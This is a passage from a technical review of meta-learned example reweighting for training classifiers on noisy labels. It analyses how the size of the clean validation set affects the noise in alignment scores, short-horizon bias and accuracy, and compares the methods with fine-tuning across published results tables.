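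A ratio of 0.2 is plausible for a task with ten classes. Suppose a training picture of a dog scores 1 against every clean picture of a dog, while its scores against the other nine classes average zero with a standard deviation of 0.4. Over all clean pictures, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.48, which gives a ratio of 0.21. Only one clean picture in ten provides useful evidence about this training picture, and ten random clean pictures include no dog 35% of the time. Taking one picture from each class lowers the chance of a wrong sign slightly, from 26% to 20%.

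Late in training, the number of clean examples that matter can also be much smaller than $M$. In the earlier case with 28 residuals of 0.01 and two of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 3 instead of 30.

Errors in the scores of different training examples are also correlated. Let $e=\nabla G-\nabla R$ be the average gradient on the clean set minus the average over all possible clean examples. The error in example $i$'s score is then $e\cdot g_i$. The same $e$ enters every score, so training examples with similar gradients get similar errors. For example, all the pictures of one breed of dog might lose their weight together, and adding more training pictures of that breed would not correct the mistake.

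### How wrong signs become wrong weights

Positive and negative errors in a score cancel on average. Learning to reweight breaks this balance by setting negative scores to zero, which removes the negative errors and keeps the positive ones. If a score has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, its average after this step is

$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\tau)+\tau\,\varphi(\mu/\tau).$$

For an example that neither helps nor harms, $\mu=0$ and the average is $0.4\tau$, so noise alone gives it some weight.

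Suppose that correctly labelled examples have a true score of $0.2\sigma$ and mislabelled ones $-0.2\sigma$. With ten clean examples, $\tau=0.32\sigma$, and the averages are $0.25\sigma$ for correct examples and $0.05\sigma$ for mislabelled ones. A mislabelled example therefore gets, on average, about a fifth as much weight as a correct one, when it should get none. If 40% of the labels are wrong and the errors are independent, the wrong labels receive about 12% of the total weight. This falls to 4% with 30 clean examples and 0.3% with 100. Noisy scores can still be useful, since even 12% is far less than the 40% that wrong labels would get with equal weights.

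When errors are shared across examples, the outcome depends more on which clean set is drawn. In the extreme case, all correct examples have the same score and all mislabelled ones have its negative. About 74% of clean sets of ten would then filter the data perfectly, and the other 26% would give all the weight to the wrong labels, at least until the model had changed enough to reverse the signs. Real data fall somewhere between this case and fully independent errors. With only one clean set, you can't tell from the scores whether it is a good or a bad draw.

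Setting negative scores to zero also stops batch noise from averaging out completely. Suppose the clean set has 1,000 examples but each step uses only ten. The mislabelled example above then gets positive weight in about a quarter of the steps and never gets negative weight to offset this. In the common form that Zhang and colleagues analyse, weights persist between steps, so opposite errors can cancel as long as a weight stays between 0 and 1.

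The rescaling makes the problem worse when the true scores are all close to zero, because the examples whose scores were raised most by error then make up the whole update.

### The signal-to-noise ratio of the weighting network

A weighting network combines the scores of many training examples before it changes, which should make its updates steadier. Du, Zhao and Li found that they are still very noisy. Let $\Delta$ be the meta-gradient for the weighting network's parameters, computed from one training batch and one clean batch. Its *gradient signal-to-noise ratio* is

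$$\text{GSNR}=\frac{\|\mathbb E[\Delta]\|^2}{\mathbb E\big[\|\Delta-\mathbb E[\Delta]\|^2\big]}.$$

The numerator is the squared length of the average meta-gradient, and the denominator is the average squared distance of batch meta-gradients from that average. A ratio of 0.01 means that the noise in a typical batch is ten times as long as the signal.

Du, Zhao and Li averaged over 100 batches after 20% and 60% of training. The ratio for the weighting network was roughly a tenth of that for the image classifier trained alongside it. Averaging $k$ independent meta-gradients multiplies the ratio by $k$, so the weighting network would need about ten times as many batches to get a direction as reliable as the classifier's.

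Their explanation begins with the concentration of weights described in the previous section. As before, $S$ is the sum of the weights in a batch and $q_i=w_i/S$. Let $h_i$ be the derivative of weight $w_i$ with respect to the weighting network's parameters. Apart from the learning rate, the meta-gradient is

$$\Delta=-\frac1S\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)\,h_i .$$

Because their weighting network ends in a sigmoid, $h_i$ is close to $w_i\zeta_i$ when the weights are small, where $\zeta_i$ is the derivative of the network's output before the sigmoid. This gives

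$$\Delta\approx-\sum_i q_i\,(a_i-\bar a)\,\zeta_i .$$

The meta-gradient is therefore an average over the training batch, weighted by the same weights that the weighting network is learning. The lower the effective sample size, the noisier this average. The next batch has a different most heavily weighted example, which may push the network in another direction.

Du, Zhao and Li prove a more general version. They first show that the meta-gradient can be very sensitive to the top example's weight, in proportion to $1/S^2$ and to the typical gap between that example's alignment score and the others. They then consider replacing the example with another random one. The resulting change in the meta-gradient gives a lower bound on its variance, and therefore an upper bound on its signal-to-noise ratio. This upper bound is lower when the gaps are wide or the total weight is small, and higher when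 the batch is large.

The theorem has two weaknesses. It assumes that the derivatives $h_i$ keep a minimum amount of random variation however small the weights become, but with a sigmoid they shrink along with the weights. In the approximation above, $S$ cancels, so shrinking all the small weights by the same factor has no effect. Concentration makes the average noisy. The bound is also very loose. If the average weight and the other terms stay the same, it grows with the sixth power of the batch size, so going from 64 to 1,024 raises it almost 17 million times. Such a high upper bound allows a better ratio but doesn't guarantee one. The measurements are better evidence, since the ratio did rise with larger batches.

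The ratio does not include the clean-set error. Its "signal" is the average meta-gradient over batches from one clean set, so it includes whatever is peculiar to that set. If a method uses the same 30 clean examples in full at every step, the clean batches add no noise and the ratio can be high, but the average meta-gradient may still point in the wrong direction.

### What larger batches can do

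Du, Zhao and Li tested three batch sizes. The table gives the average accuracy for each, in per cent, and four of the results that went into the averages. PACS is a collection of pictures in four styles. A model trains on pictures in one style, along with synthetic pictures, and has to classify pictures in another.

| Batch size | Average | Waterbirds | CelebA | PACS, trained on photos | PACS, trained on sketches |
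|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 68.26 | 70.13 | 78.52 | 60.08 | 76.62 |
| 64 | 70.96 | 81.82 | 80.27 | 64.40 | 73.62 |
| 256 | 72.68 | 81.64 | 84.68 | 67.32 | 77.66 |
| 1,024 | 73.75 | 81.81 | 85.01 | 71.16 | 79.06 |

Average accuracy rose by 2.79 percentage points from the smallest batch to the largest. For models trained on sketches, learning weights with a batch of 64 was worse than no selection. But a large batch alone was not enough. With 1,024 examples per batch but raw images as the weighting network's input, average accuracy was 68.20%, about the same as with no selection. With the training loss as the only input, as in Meta-Weight-Net, it was 69.85%.

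Only Waterbirds, with 1,439 clean pictures, had enough to fill a clean batch of 1,024, and its accuracy didn't change with batch size. CelebA had 500 and the PACS styles had between 171 and 398, so their clean batches must have repeated pictures or held fewer than 1,024. For models trained on photos, the three clean sets had 208, 237 and 398 pictures, so a batch of 256 could already include all or most of them. Accuracy still rose by almost four points when the batch grew to 1,024. The benefit probably came mainly from the larger training batches, which spread the weight over more examples.

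When a batch of 1,024 is drawn from a clean set of 30, each example repeats about 34 times, but the variance from the choice of clean set stays at $\sigma^2/30$. Enlarging the training batch reduces only the noise from the training examples. The weighting network then follows the meta-gradient for those 30 clean examples more closely, including its errors.

Reducing gradient noise could speed up meta-overfitting. Du, Zhao and Li note that moderate gradient noise can act as a regulariser and improve performance on new data. They did not test different batch sizes on a clean set of only a few dozen examples, so it is unclear whether large batches help or hurt there.

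Unstable training can also have causes other than noisy batches. In the experiment by Du, Li and Yang described earlier, the rankings got worse even with fixed scores.

### Bias from looking one step ahead

Even with unlimited clean data, the meta-gradient would have an error, because the look-ahead step measures the effect of the weights after one update rather than after full training. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied this problem for learning rates in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. They used a quadratic loss whose minimum shifts randomly at each step to imitate the noise of training in batches.

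Wu and colleagues found that the learning rate with the best result after one step is also the best in the long run if there is no noise, or if the curvature and the noise are the same in every direction. When the loss is both noisy and much steeper in some directions than in others, the one-step choice shrinks far too quickly. Noise makes the parameters fluctuate in the steep directions, and a smaller learning rate reduces this immediately, so the loss drops. But progress in the flat directions takes many steps, and a small learning rate makes it much slower. When Wu and colleagues tuned learning rates for neural networks, the chosen rates were several orders of magnitude too small, even with a look-ahead of 100 steps.

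Ren and colleagues cite this result as a reason to rescale the example weights so that they sum to one. Rescaling stops the look-ahead from shrinking the whole update, but it doesn't correct how the weight is divided among the examples.

To see how that division can go wrong, suppose the clean loss is $\tfrac12(100x^2+y^2)$ and the model is at $x=0.1$ and $y=5$. The steep direction $x$ accounts for 0.5 of the loss and the flat direction $y$ for 12.5. A training example with gradient $(1,0)$ scores $100\times0.1=10$, and one with gradient $(0,1)$ scores 5. The first example gets twice the weight, even though it reduces the smaller part of the loss. Without noise, $x$ would soon reach zero and the second example would then get more weight. If noise keeps moving $x$ away from zero, examples that move it back keep getting weight. This is only an analogy with the result of Wu and colleagues, which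 concerns a single learning rate for the whole model.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They learned example weights for reward models by differentiating through long stretches of training (the whole run, a tenth of it or a twentieth). Cutting the stretches to a few steps made the results considerably worse, which they suggest may partly explain why earlier attempts at example weighting failed. In one comparison, they trained on 30,000 human judgements and aimed for good performance on science, mathematics and coding questions. Once they allowed at least four full training runs, none of the alternatives, including single-step differentiation, both used less compute and gave better results than differentiating through long stretches.

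The clean set for those questions had 6,796 answer pairs, so the clean-set error was probably small and the comparison mainly reflects the bias. With 30 clean examples, a longer look-ahead would predict the loss on those 30 more accurately, but it wouldn't make them more representative of the task. Bao and colleagues' bounds also grow with the number of model updates between weight updates. Looking further ahead could therefore reduce the bias but increase meta-overfitting.

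### Using only some of the layers

The alignment score is a sum over the model's layers, and some layers may add more noise than information. In *Faster Meta Update Strategy for Noise-Robust Deep Learning*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) trained a small on-off switch for each layer and kept about four layers at a time. With 60% of the CIFAR-100 labels randomised, the meta-gradient from these layers stayed reasonably close to the full one on average and had much lower variance. The method also cut each Meta-Weight-Net training step from 933 milliseconds to 284.

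At 60% noise, Meta-Weight-Net's accuracy also improved, from 84.5% to 85.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.7% to 62.9% on CIFAR-100. Learning to reweight gained 0.6 and 0.8 points on the same two datasets. These figures are the highest test accuracy at any point in training, so they overstate what a user without test labels would get and don't show whether accuracy fell late in training.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the lower variance caused the improvement, but their other tests only partly support this. Keeping four layers chosen at random lowered the CIFAR-100 result to 61.2%, and keeping sixteen raised it to 62.1%, so the choice of layers matters more than using few of them. They report in the *Supplementary Materials* that the switches mostly selected layers near the output. Part of the gain came from an extra loss term that pulls the average training gradient in the last layer towards the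 clean one. Without that term, the switches reached 62.0% on CIFAR-100, only 0.3 points above the full meta-gradient.

The Meta-Weight-Net runs used the original settings, with 1,000 clean images. Dropping layers could also reduce the clean-set error if the clean examples are especially unrepresentative in the layers the switches turn off. But the switches are trained on the same clean loss as the example weights, so with only a few dozen clean examples they might instead keep the layers that fit those examples best.

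## What happens to accuracy as the clean set shrinks

Accuracy usually falls as the clean set shrinks, but in most published experiments it stays above the no-correction baseline when many training labels are wrong. When few are wrong, learning example weights often does worse than the baseline, even with 1,000 clean images. Few experiments vary the size of the clean set, and some of those leave out the baseline, so there is little evidence about sets of a few dozen examples.

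### What a fair comparison needs

Learned weights can still help even if accuracy falls as the clean set shrinks. If a model drops from 95% to 85% but would reach only 60% without the weights, they are still worth learning. A fair test therefore includes a no-correction baseline that uses the same network and the same noisy data.

It also draws the clean set several times. In the previous section's extreme case, 26% of clean sets of ten gave all the weight to wrong labels. Three random draws would include none of these sets 41% of the time ($0.74^3$), and the reported average would then look excellent. Changing only the network's random starting point doesn't help, because the same clean images still guide every run. Ren and colleagues averaged over five random splits of clean and noisy labels. Shu and colleagues also repeated their noisy-label experiments five times, but they mention changing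 only the starting point and the label noise.

The test must not use extra clean labels for tuning, because someone with 30 clean labels doesn't have another 5,000 for choosing a learning rate or deciding when to stop training. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning their baselines on 5,000 held-out images with the same kind of noise as the training set.

Choosing a model by its accuracy on noisy held-out labels can pick the worse one, though. Suppose that 40% of the pictures in every other class are labelled "cat", whatever they look like. Among the pictures that don't show cats, one model gets 85% right and calls 5% cats, so it agrees with the noisy labels on $0.6\times0.85+0.4\times0.05=53\%$ of them. A second model gets only 70% right and calls the other 30% cats, yet it agrees on $0.6\times0.70+0.4\times0.30=54\%$. Baselines tuned on noisy labels may therefore be weaker than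 they could be, which makes correction look better.

### Meta-Weight-Net with five clean images per class

Du, Zhao and Li compared Meta-Weight-Net with ordinary training ("no selection") when the clean set had five images per class. As in their other experiments, the task was to select useful synthetic images, not to find wrong labels.

Meta-Weight-Net averaged 57.01% accuracy across three datasets, compared with 57.76% with no selection. The whole loss came from Waterbirds, where accuracy was 67.55% instead of 70.31%. Meta-Weight-Net was ahead by 0.07 percentage points on CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and 0.45 on Texture.

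With the full clean set, Meta-Weight-Net averaged 58.70% on the same three datasets, one point above the baseline. Shrinking the clean set therefore turned a small average gain into a small average loss. On CelebA, however, Meta-Weight-Net went from 2.5 points below the baseline with the full clean set to matching it with five images per class.

One possible reason is that the classifier soon fitted the few clean images, so the meta-gradient faded and the weights stayed nearly equal. Another is chance, which is hard to rule out because Du, Zhao and Li give one figure per dataset without a measure of spread. If each accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the average difference over three datasets would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so a loss of 0.75 points could easily be due to chance. The baseline for Waterbirds also differs slightly between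 their tables (70.31% and 70.13%), but this changes the average by only 0.06 points.

Meta-Weight-Net also did poorly in a separate test with a different classifier, a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. It averaged 65.84%, compared with 66.30% for no selection, and scored lower on both Waterbirds and CelebA. So having only five clean images per class cannot be the only reason for its poor results.

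Part of the reason may be how Du, Zhao and Li implemented Meta-Weight-Net. They say they left the weights unnormalised, whereas the code that Shu and colleagues published rescales the weights in each batch to add up to one. Without rescaling, a batch with mostly low weights produces a smaller training step, so the classifier may learn more slowly.

With five clean images per class, the method that Du, Zhao and Li propose averaged 61.48% accuracy, 3.72 points above the baseline. That is about half of its 7.70-point gain with the full clean set. The proportion varied by dataset. The method kept 7.2 of 11.7 points on Waterbirds, but only 1.0 of 4.9 on Texture.

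This method uses the clean images to compute both the meta-gradient and some of the weighting network's inputs. These inputs include a training image's similarity to its three nearest clean images and its distance from the average clean image of its class. With five clean images per class, that average is unreliable. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of a smaller clean set on the meta-gradient from its effect on the inputs.

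A simpler method, which trains a second classifier on the clean images and uses its confidence to select training images, lost more of its gain. It beat the baseline on these three datasets by about 5.6 points with the full clean set, but by only 0.8 points with five images per class. This method has no nested optimisation, so methods that don't use a meta-gradient can also lose accuracy when clean data are scarce.

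### Learning to reweight with 15 clean images

Ren and colleagues reported much more encouraging results in 2018. They varied the size of the clean set on CIFAR-10 after changing 40% of the labels to a single class, "cat". With only 15 clean images across all ten classes, accuracy was about two points lower than with larger clean sets. Accuracy did not improve beyond 100 clean images.

In the paper's main results for this kind of noise, learning to reweight reached 86.73% accuracy with 100 clean images, averaged over five choices of the single class. The no-correction baseline reached 59.54%, or 64.96% with early stopping. A two-point drop with 15 clean images would still leave the method about 25 points above the baseline and 20 above the early-stopped version.

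This kind of noise is unusually easy to correct with a few clean images, because every wrong label is "cat". For every 100 pictures of cats, another 360 from the other nine classes are also labelled "cat", so about 78% of the "cat" labels are wrong. A method can remove much of the damage just by giving less weight to everything labelled "cat".

Ren and colleagues weighted each class by its true share of correct labels, which a practitioner would not know, and reached 79.17% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This rule achieved about 20 of the 27 points that learning to reweight gained. A handful of clean images may be enough to reveal an error that affects a whole class. If the wrong labels are spread randomly across all classes, no class-wide rule can find them, and the method has to judge each image individually.

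An even smaller clean set worked on an easier task. Ren and colleagues trained a network to distinguish handwritten 4s from 9s, with up to 200 times as many 9s as 4s. They learned the example weights using ten clean images, five of each digit, which they took from the training set so that the method had no additional data. Over ten random splits, the error rate rose by only about two percentage points at the most extreme imbalance, much less than with the standard remedies they tried. Here too the problem affected a whole class, and two classes need fewer clean examples than ten classes do.

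*Reimplementation of Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Patil, Boardley and colleagues, 2024) is a course project on classifying photographs of skin lesions into seven types, some of them rare. It used three clean images per type, or 21 in total. Learning to reweight reached an accuracy of 65.56%, averaged equally over the types, compared with 14.07% for ordinary training.

The size of that gain is not a believable measure of the method. Guessing among seven types would give 14.3%, so the baseline had learned nothing useful. It recognised only 7% of ordinary moles, by far the most common type in the dataset, although training on imbalanced data normally favours the largest class. Something probably went wrong in training or testing it. Patil and colleagues also used another 15 images per type to check the model after each epoch, so the experiment set aside 126 images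 in total. The experiment still shows that the algorithm can train a usable classifier with 21 images guiding the weights.

### One, five or ten clean images per class

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran the most detailed test of clean-set size in *Distilling Effective Supervision from Severe Label Noise* (2019). They replaced up to 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at random and used one, five or ten clean images per class, which is 10, 50 or 100 images for CIFAR-10 and ten times as many for CIFAR-100.

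This method extends learning to reweight. It learns a weight for each training picture and also uses the clean loss to decide whether to keep the picture's label or replace it with the model's own prediction. A mislabeled picture can then still contribute to training under a new label. The method also trains on blends of clean and noisy pictures, so the clean labels affect the model directly as well as through the weights.

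Most of the damage from shrinking the clean set came below five images per class:

- With 40% noise, going from ten to five images per class cost 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100. Going from five to one cost another 1.0 and 4.5 points.
- With 80% noise, the first cut cost 1.9 points on both datasets, and the second cost another 3.9 and 11.5.

A single clean image may be a poor example of its class, and the method has no other clean image of that class to compare it with. Accuracy fell more with noisier labels and on CIFAR-100, where the classes are harder to tell apart. The total number of clean images is a poor guide to accuracy across tasks. With 100 clean images and 80% noise, accuracy was 93.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.1% when training without noise. On CIFAR-100, where 100 images means one per class, it was 62.1%, against 81.6% without noise.

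The results also became less predictable. On CIFAR-10 with 80% noise, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report a spread of ±0.5 points with 100 clean images, ±3.0 with 50 and ±5.1 with 10. Random error in the alignment scores grows as $1/\sqrt M$, which would make it about three times as large with 10 images as with 100. The measured spread grew about tenfold, though a spread estimated from a few runs is rough. Accuracy with 10 images averaged 87.9%, but a practitioner has only one clean set and may get a result well below that average. If ±5.1 is a standard deviation and the results are roughly normal, about one run in six would end below 83%.

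The tables don't include the same network trained on the noisy labels without correction. Ren and colleagues and Shu and colleagues both trained that type of network without correction on labels with 40% random noise, and it reached about 68% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reached 94.5% and 75.1% with one clean image per class, so correction almost certainly helped. But much of the advantage may not come from the weights. They report that their learning-rate schedule alone added three to five points over the usual one.

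On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, learning to reweight reached 86.9% accuracy using 1,000 clean images, while the newer method reached 94.5% using ten. The rest of the training procedure can therefore matter more than a hundredfold difference in the size of the clean set.

*Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026) describes a method that can work even without checked labels. It uses training pictures with low losses as a substitute clean set, on the assumption that their labels are probably right. For ANIMAL-10N, a collection of animal photographs with naturally occurring label errors, the substitute set had 1,000 pictures, 100 from each class. The method still did better than training directly on the noisy data, but accuracy fell heavily when the classes in the substitute set were unbalanced. A few wrong labels in the set used to guide training may therefore do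 less harm than class imbalance, which also occurs when a few dozen clean examples are drawn at random.

### When there is little to correct

Shu and colleagues found that learning to reweight lowered accuracy on correctly labelled data by more than the slight amount Ren and colleagues reported. With 1,000 clean images and no noise, it reached 92.38% on CIFAR-10, against 95.60% for the baseline, and 72.99% on CIFAR-100, against 79.95%. Meta-Weight-Net came closer, scoring 0.4 to 1.2 points below the baseline in four tests with two kinds of network.

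The size of this loss is uncertain. For the same kind of network trained without label noise, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues list learning to reweight at 96.1% and 81.2%, almost equal to ordinary training. They don't explain why these figures are so much higher than those of Shu and colleagues. Their noise-free figures for their own method are identical to the last decimal for all three clean-set sizes, so they probably measured it only once per dataset. We therefore can't tell from those figures how clean-set size affects accuracy when the labels are right.

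The results of Shu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much noise is needed before correction improves accuracy. On CIFAR-10, learning to reweight was 3.2 points less accurate than the baseline with no noise and 18.9 points more accurate with 40% random noise. If the difference changes linearly, the two methods would be equally accurate at about 6% noise. The same calculation gives 17% for CIFAR-100. For Meta-Weight-Net, it gives about 2% and 3% on the two datasets.

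These estimates are for 1,000 clean images. A smaller clean set makes the weights less accurate without changing the baseline, so the break-even point should rise. In the earlier example with a single constant to estimate, small errors in the training data likewise took more clean examples to correct than large ones. Thirty clean labels are therefore less likely to help when 5% of the training labels are wrong than when 40% are.

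Shu and colleagues did not vary the size of the clean set systematically, but they used only ten clean images per class in their experiment on class imbalance. The gains from learning to reweight again depended on how flawed the data was. On CIFAR-10, the method gained 3.8 points over the baseline when the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest, and lost 1.2 when it was ten times the size. It did worse than the baseline in six of the 12 tests and averaged 63.64%, against the baseline's 63.89%. It did worse even on CIFAR-100 with the most extreme imbalance, where the smallest class had only two training images.

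Meta-Weight-Net did worse than the baseline in only two of these 12 tests, the two with balanced classes. It weights all examples with one curve, so it has less freedom to fit the clean images than learning to reweight does, which may explain the difference.

Two Meta-Weight-Net results on balanced CIFAR-10 with correct labels differ in both clean-set size and training settings, so they don't show whether a smaller clean set reduces accuracy. Accuracy was 92.66% with 100 clean images in the imbalance experiment and 92.04% with 1,000 in the noisy-label experiment. Shu and colleagues trained the classifier for 100 epochs in the first and 60 in the second. They also set the weighting network's learning rate 100 times lower in the first, so the network had less chance to overfit.

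Learning to reweight has the same accuracy on balanced CIFAR-10 in both experiments, 89.25%. Two runs with different clean sets would be unlikely to match to the second decimal, so Shu and colleagues probably used one measurement in both tables.

### Text classifiers and language models

*Meta Label Correction for Learning with Weak Supervision* (Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais, 2019) compares learning to reweight with its own method, which corrects labels instead of weighting examples. The experiments used 0.1%, 1% or 5% of each training set as clean data, which is about 7, 69 or 346 reviews for one collection of film reviews. The main table averages over the three sizes and many noise levels, so it doesn't show the effect of the clean set's size.

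The learning-to-reweight method has also been tested with very small clean sets on BERT, a language model from 2018. With 20 clean reviews, it classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative with 90.0% accuracy and Amazon reviews with 89.2%. The noisy training sets had 560,000 and 3.6 million reviews, respectively. The method reached 91.6% on news articles in four categories with 60 clean examples, and 97.9% on encyclopedia entries in 14 categories with 140.

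These are good results for so few clean labels, but Zheng and colleagues don't report BERT's accuracy when trained on the noisy data with equal weights, which might be quite high. They set the noise level to 0.6 in these tests. If that means replacing 60% of the labels with a class chosen at random, half of the replacements would be correct by chance when there are only two classes, so only 30% of the review labels would be wrong. With hundreds of thousands of reviews, the correct majority could be enough to train an accurate classifier.

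*ScaleBiO* (2024) applies nested optimisation to much larger language models, with up to about 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, its learned weights improved results by 1% to 9% over several alternatives, including uniform sampling, the equivalent of the no-correction baseline. This is evidence that learned weights can help large models, but it doesn't show how many clean examples they need.

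*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) starts with a random selection of training data and estimates how adding a copy of each training example would change the loss on the target task. It then changes the selection and repeats. The estimate is for a copy added at a chosen point in training, so it can capture effects that a single look-ahead step misses. This method would not remove the error that comes from using a small clean set.

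### How often correction did worse than no correction

The table below gives accuracy in per cent. Where a row covers several tests, the accuracies are averages, and the last column counts the tests in which correction did worse than the baseline. A dash means the source gives no baseline.

| Source | Method and data | Clean examples | With correction | Without | Tests below baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
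| Du, Zhao and Li | Meta-Weight-Net, synthetic pictures | 5 per class | 57.01 | 57.76 | 1 of 3 |
| | The same | Full set | 58.70 | 57.70 | 1 of 3 |
| | The same, ViT | Full set | 65.84 | 66.30 | 2 of 3 |
| | Their own method | 5 per class | 61.48 | 57.76 | 0 of 3 |
| | The same | Full set | 65.40 | 57.70 | 0 of 3 |
| | The same, ViT | Full set | 71.60 | 66.30 | 0 of 3 |
| Ren and colleagues | Learning to reweight, CIFAR-10, 40% changed to one class | 15 | About 85 | About 60 | 0 of 1 |
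| | The same | 100 | 86.73 | 59.54 | 0 of 1 |
| | The same, CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 59.30 | 37.82 | 0 of 1 |
| Shu and colleagues | Learning to reweight, class imbalance | 10 per class | 63.64 | 63.89 | 6 of 12 |
| | Meta-Weight-Net, class imbalance | 10 per class | 66.63 | 63.89 | 2 of 12 |
| | Learning to reweight, no noise | 1,000 | 79.68 | 84.74 | 4 of 4 |
| | Meta-Weight-Net, no noise | 1,000 | 83.86 | 84.74 | 4 of 4 |
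| | Learning to reweight, 20% to 60% noise | 1,000 | 70.01 | 55.59 | 0 of 8 |
| | Meta-Weight-Net, 20% to 60% noise | 1,000 | 75.07 | 55.59 | 0 of 8 |
| Patil and colleagues | Learning to reweight, skin lesions | 21 | 65.56 | 14.07 | 0 of 1 |
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | Weights and new labels, CIFAR-10, 40% noise | 10 / 50 / 100 | 94.5 / 95.5 / 95.9 | – | – |
| | The same, 80% noise | 10 / 50 / 100 | 87.9 / 91.8 / 93.7 | – | – |
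| | CIFAR-100, 40% noise | 100 / 500 / 1,000 | 75.1 / 79.6 / 80.2 | – | – |
| | The same, 80% noise | 100 / 500 / 1,000 | 62.1 / 73.6 / 75.5 | – | – |
| Zheng and colleagues | Learning to reweight, Yelp reviews | 20 | 90.0 | – | – |
| | The same, Amazon reviews | 20 | 89.2 | – | – |
| | The same, news articles | 60 | 91.6 | – | – |
| | The same, encyclopedia entries | 140 | 97.9 | – | – |

Correction did worse than the baseline about as often with small clean sets, meaning about ten examples per class or fewer, as with larger ones (13 of 46 tests and 7 of 24). The small group includes the CIFAR-100 tests with 1,000 clean images, which is only about ten per class. Correction did worse in all 12 tests with correct labels and balanced classes. Without those tests, it did worse in 5 of 38 tests with small clean sets and 3 of 20 with larger ones. That difference is too small to mean much, since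 the tests cover different tasks and many share the same data.

In the 19 tests with wrong labels and a reported baseline, correction never did worse than the baseline. This count excludes the results of Zhang, Holtz and colleagues described earlier, because it is unclear at which epoch they measured their baseline. In those results, Meta-Weight-Net ended below equal weighting in three of six tests.

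Only two of the 19 tests used 100 clean images or fewer, and in each, all the mislabeled images had the same label. No test in the table compares weights learned from a few dozen clean examples with a baseline when wrong labels are scattered over all the classes, or when fewer than 20% of the labels are wrong. Learning good weights would be hardest under those conditions.

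## Whether the clean labels are better used for direct training

Learned example weights can beat the no-correction baseline and still be a poor use of the clean labels, because the baseline doesn't use those labels at all. A common way to train on them directly is *fine-tuning*, which here means training the model on the noisy data first and then on the clean examples alone. Learned weights have done slightly or moderately better than fine-tuning for networks that start from random parameters, but fine-tuning has usually matched them for networks already trained on large amounts of other data, even with five clean examples per class.

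### Two uses of the same gradient

Fine-tuning and reweighting both use the average clean gradient $\nabla G$. A fine-tuning step moves the model by $-\alpha\nabla G$, while reweighting uses $\nabla G$ only to score the training examples and then moves the model along their gradients.

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025) point out in *Train on Validation (ToV)* that a small training step on example $i$ lowers the clean loss by about $\alpha a_i$, where $a_i$ is the alignment score, and that a step of the same size on the clean set lowers the loss of example $i$ by the same amount. A direct training step therefore uses all the information about the clean set that the alignment scores contain. To select training data for language models, they train briefly on the clean set and look for the training examples whose losses change most. With 1,024 clean examples, this gave a lower test loss than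 existing selection methods in most of their experiments.

What reweighting adds comes from the training data. Before learning to reweight sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest, its step is proportional to

$$\sum_i a_i\,g_i=\Big(\sum_i g_i g_i^{\top}\Big)\nabla G .$$

The matrix in brackets stretches $\nabla G$ in directions that many training gradients share and shrinks it in the others. Suppose $\nabla G=(1,1)$, where the first component is common to the whole task and the second is specific to the clean images. A batch has 100 training gradients of the form $(\pm1,\pm0.1)$, with the four combinations of signs equally frequent. The weighted step is proportional to $(100,1)$, and setting negative scores to zero only halves both numbers. Fine-tuning would take a step proportional to $(1,1)$, which gives both components equal weight.

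This filtering is harmful when the noisy data lack something that the model could learn from the clean examples. For example, a rule might label every review containing the word "great" as positive, including the sarcastic ones. The weights can remove the mislabelled reviews, but the model still needs sarcastic reviews with the right label, which fine-tuning on clean examples can provide.

### The controls of 2018

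Ren and colleagues recognised that their method had an unfair advantage over baselines that never saw the clean images, so they fine-tuned several baselines on those images for another 5,000 steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent when 40% of the labels are wrong. The clean set has 1,000 images, except in the third column, where it has 100.

| Training | CIFAR-10, random noise | CIFAR-100, random noise | CIFAR-10, one-class noise | CIFAR-100, one-class noise |
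|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 46.64 | 9.94 | 15.90 | 8.06 |
| Equal weights | 67.97 | 50.66 | 59.54 | 37.82 |
| Equal weights, then fine-tuning | 78.66 | 54.52 | 82.82 | 54.23 |
| The same, with early stopping | – | – | 85.19 | 55.22 |
| Random weights | 86.06 | 58.01 | 69.51 | 36.56 |
| Random weights, then fine-tuning | 86.55 | 58.54 | – | – |
| Learned weights | 86.92 | 61.34 | 86.73 | 59.30 |

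When all the wrong labels belong to one class, learned weights have a much smaller advantage over fine-tuning than over equal weights. On CIFAR-10, early stopping and fine-tuning with the same 100 clean images achieved 94% of the gain that learned weights achieved over equal weights. On CIFAR-100, they achieved 81% of it, leaving learned weights 4.1 points ahead.

The advantage was larger with fewer clean images. When Ren and colleagues cut the CIFAR-10 clean set to 15 images, fine-tuning lost much more accuracy than learned weights did, and it matched them only at around 1,000 images. This is the best evidence that learned weights can make better use of a few dozen clean examples, but it comes from one dataset and the kind of noise that is easiest to correct. Fine-tuning for 5,000 steps is also very long for 15 images, so a gentler run might have lost less accuracy. Ren and colleagues suggest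 combining the two approaches, but their tables don't include learned weights followed by fine-tuning.

### What random weights reveal

The random weights in the table use no clean labels. For each example in a batch, Ren and colleagues replaced the alignment score with a random number from a normal distribution. On CIFAR-10 with random label noise, this gained 18.1 points over equal weights, while learned weights gained 19.0. Random weights therefore achieved about 95% of the improvement without a clean set. After fine-tuning, they were 0.37 points behind learned weights, with 95% confidence intervals of ±0.24 for random weights and ±0.19 for learned weights.

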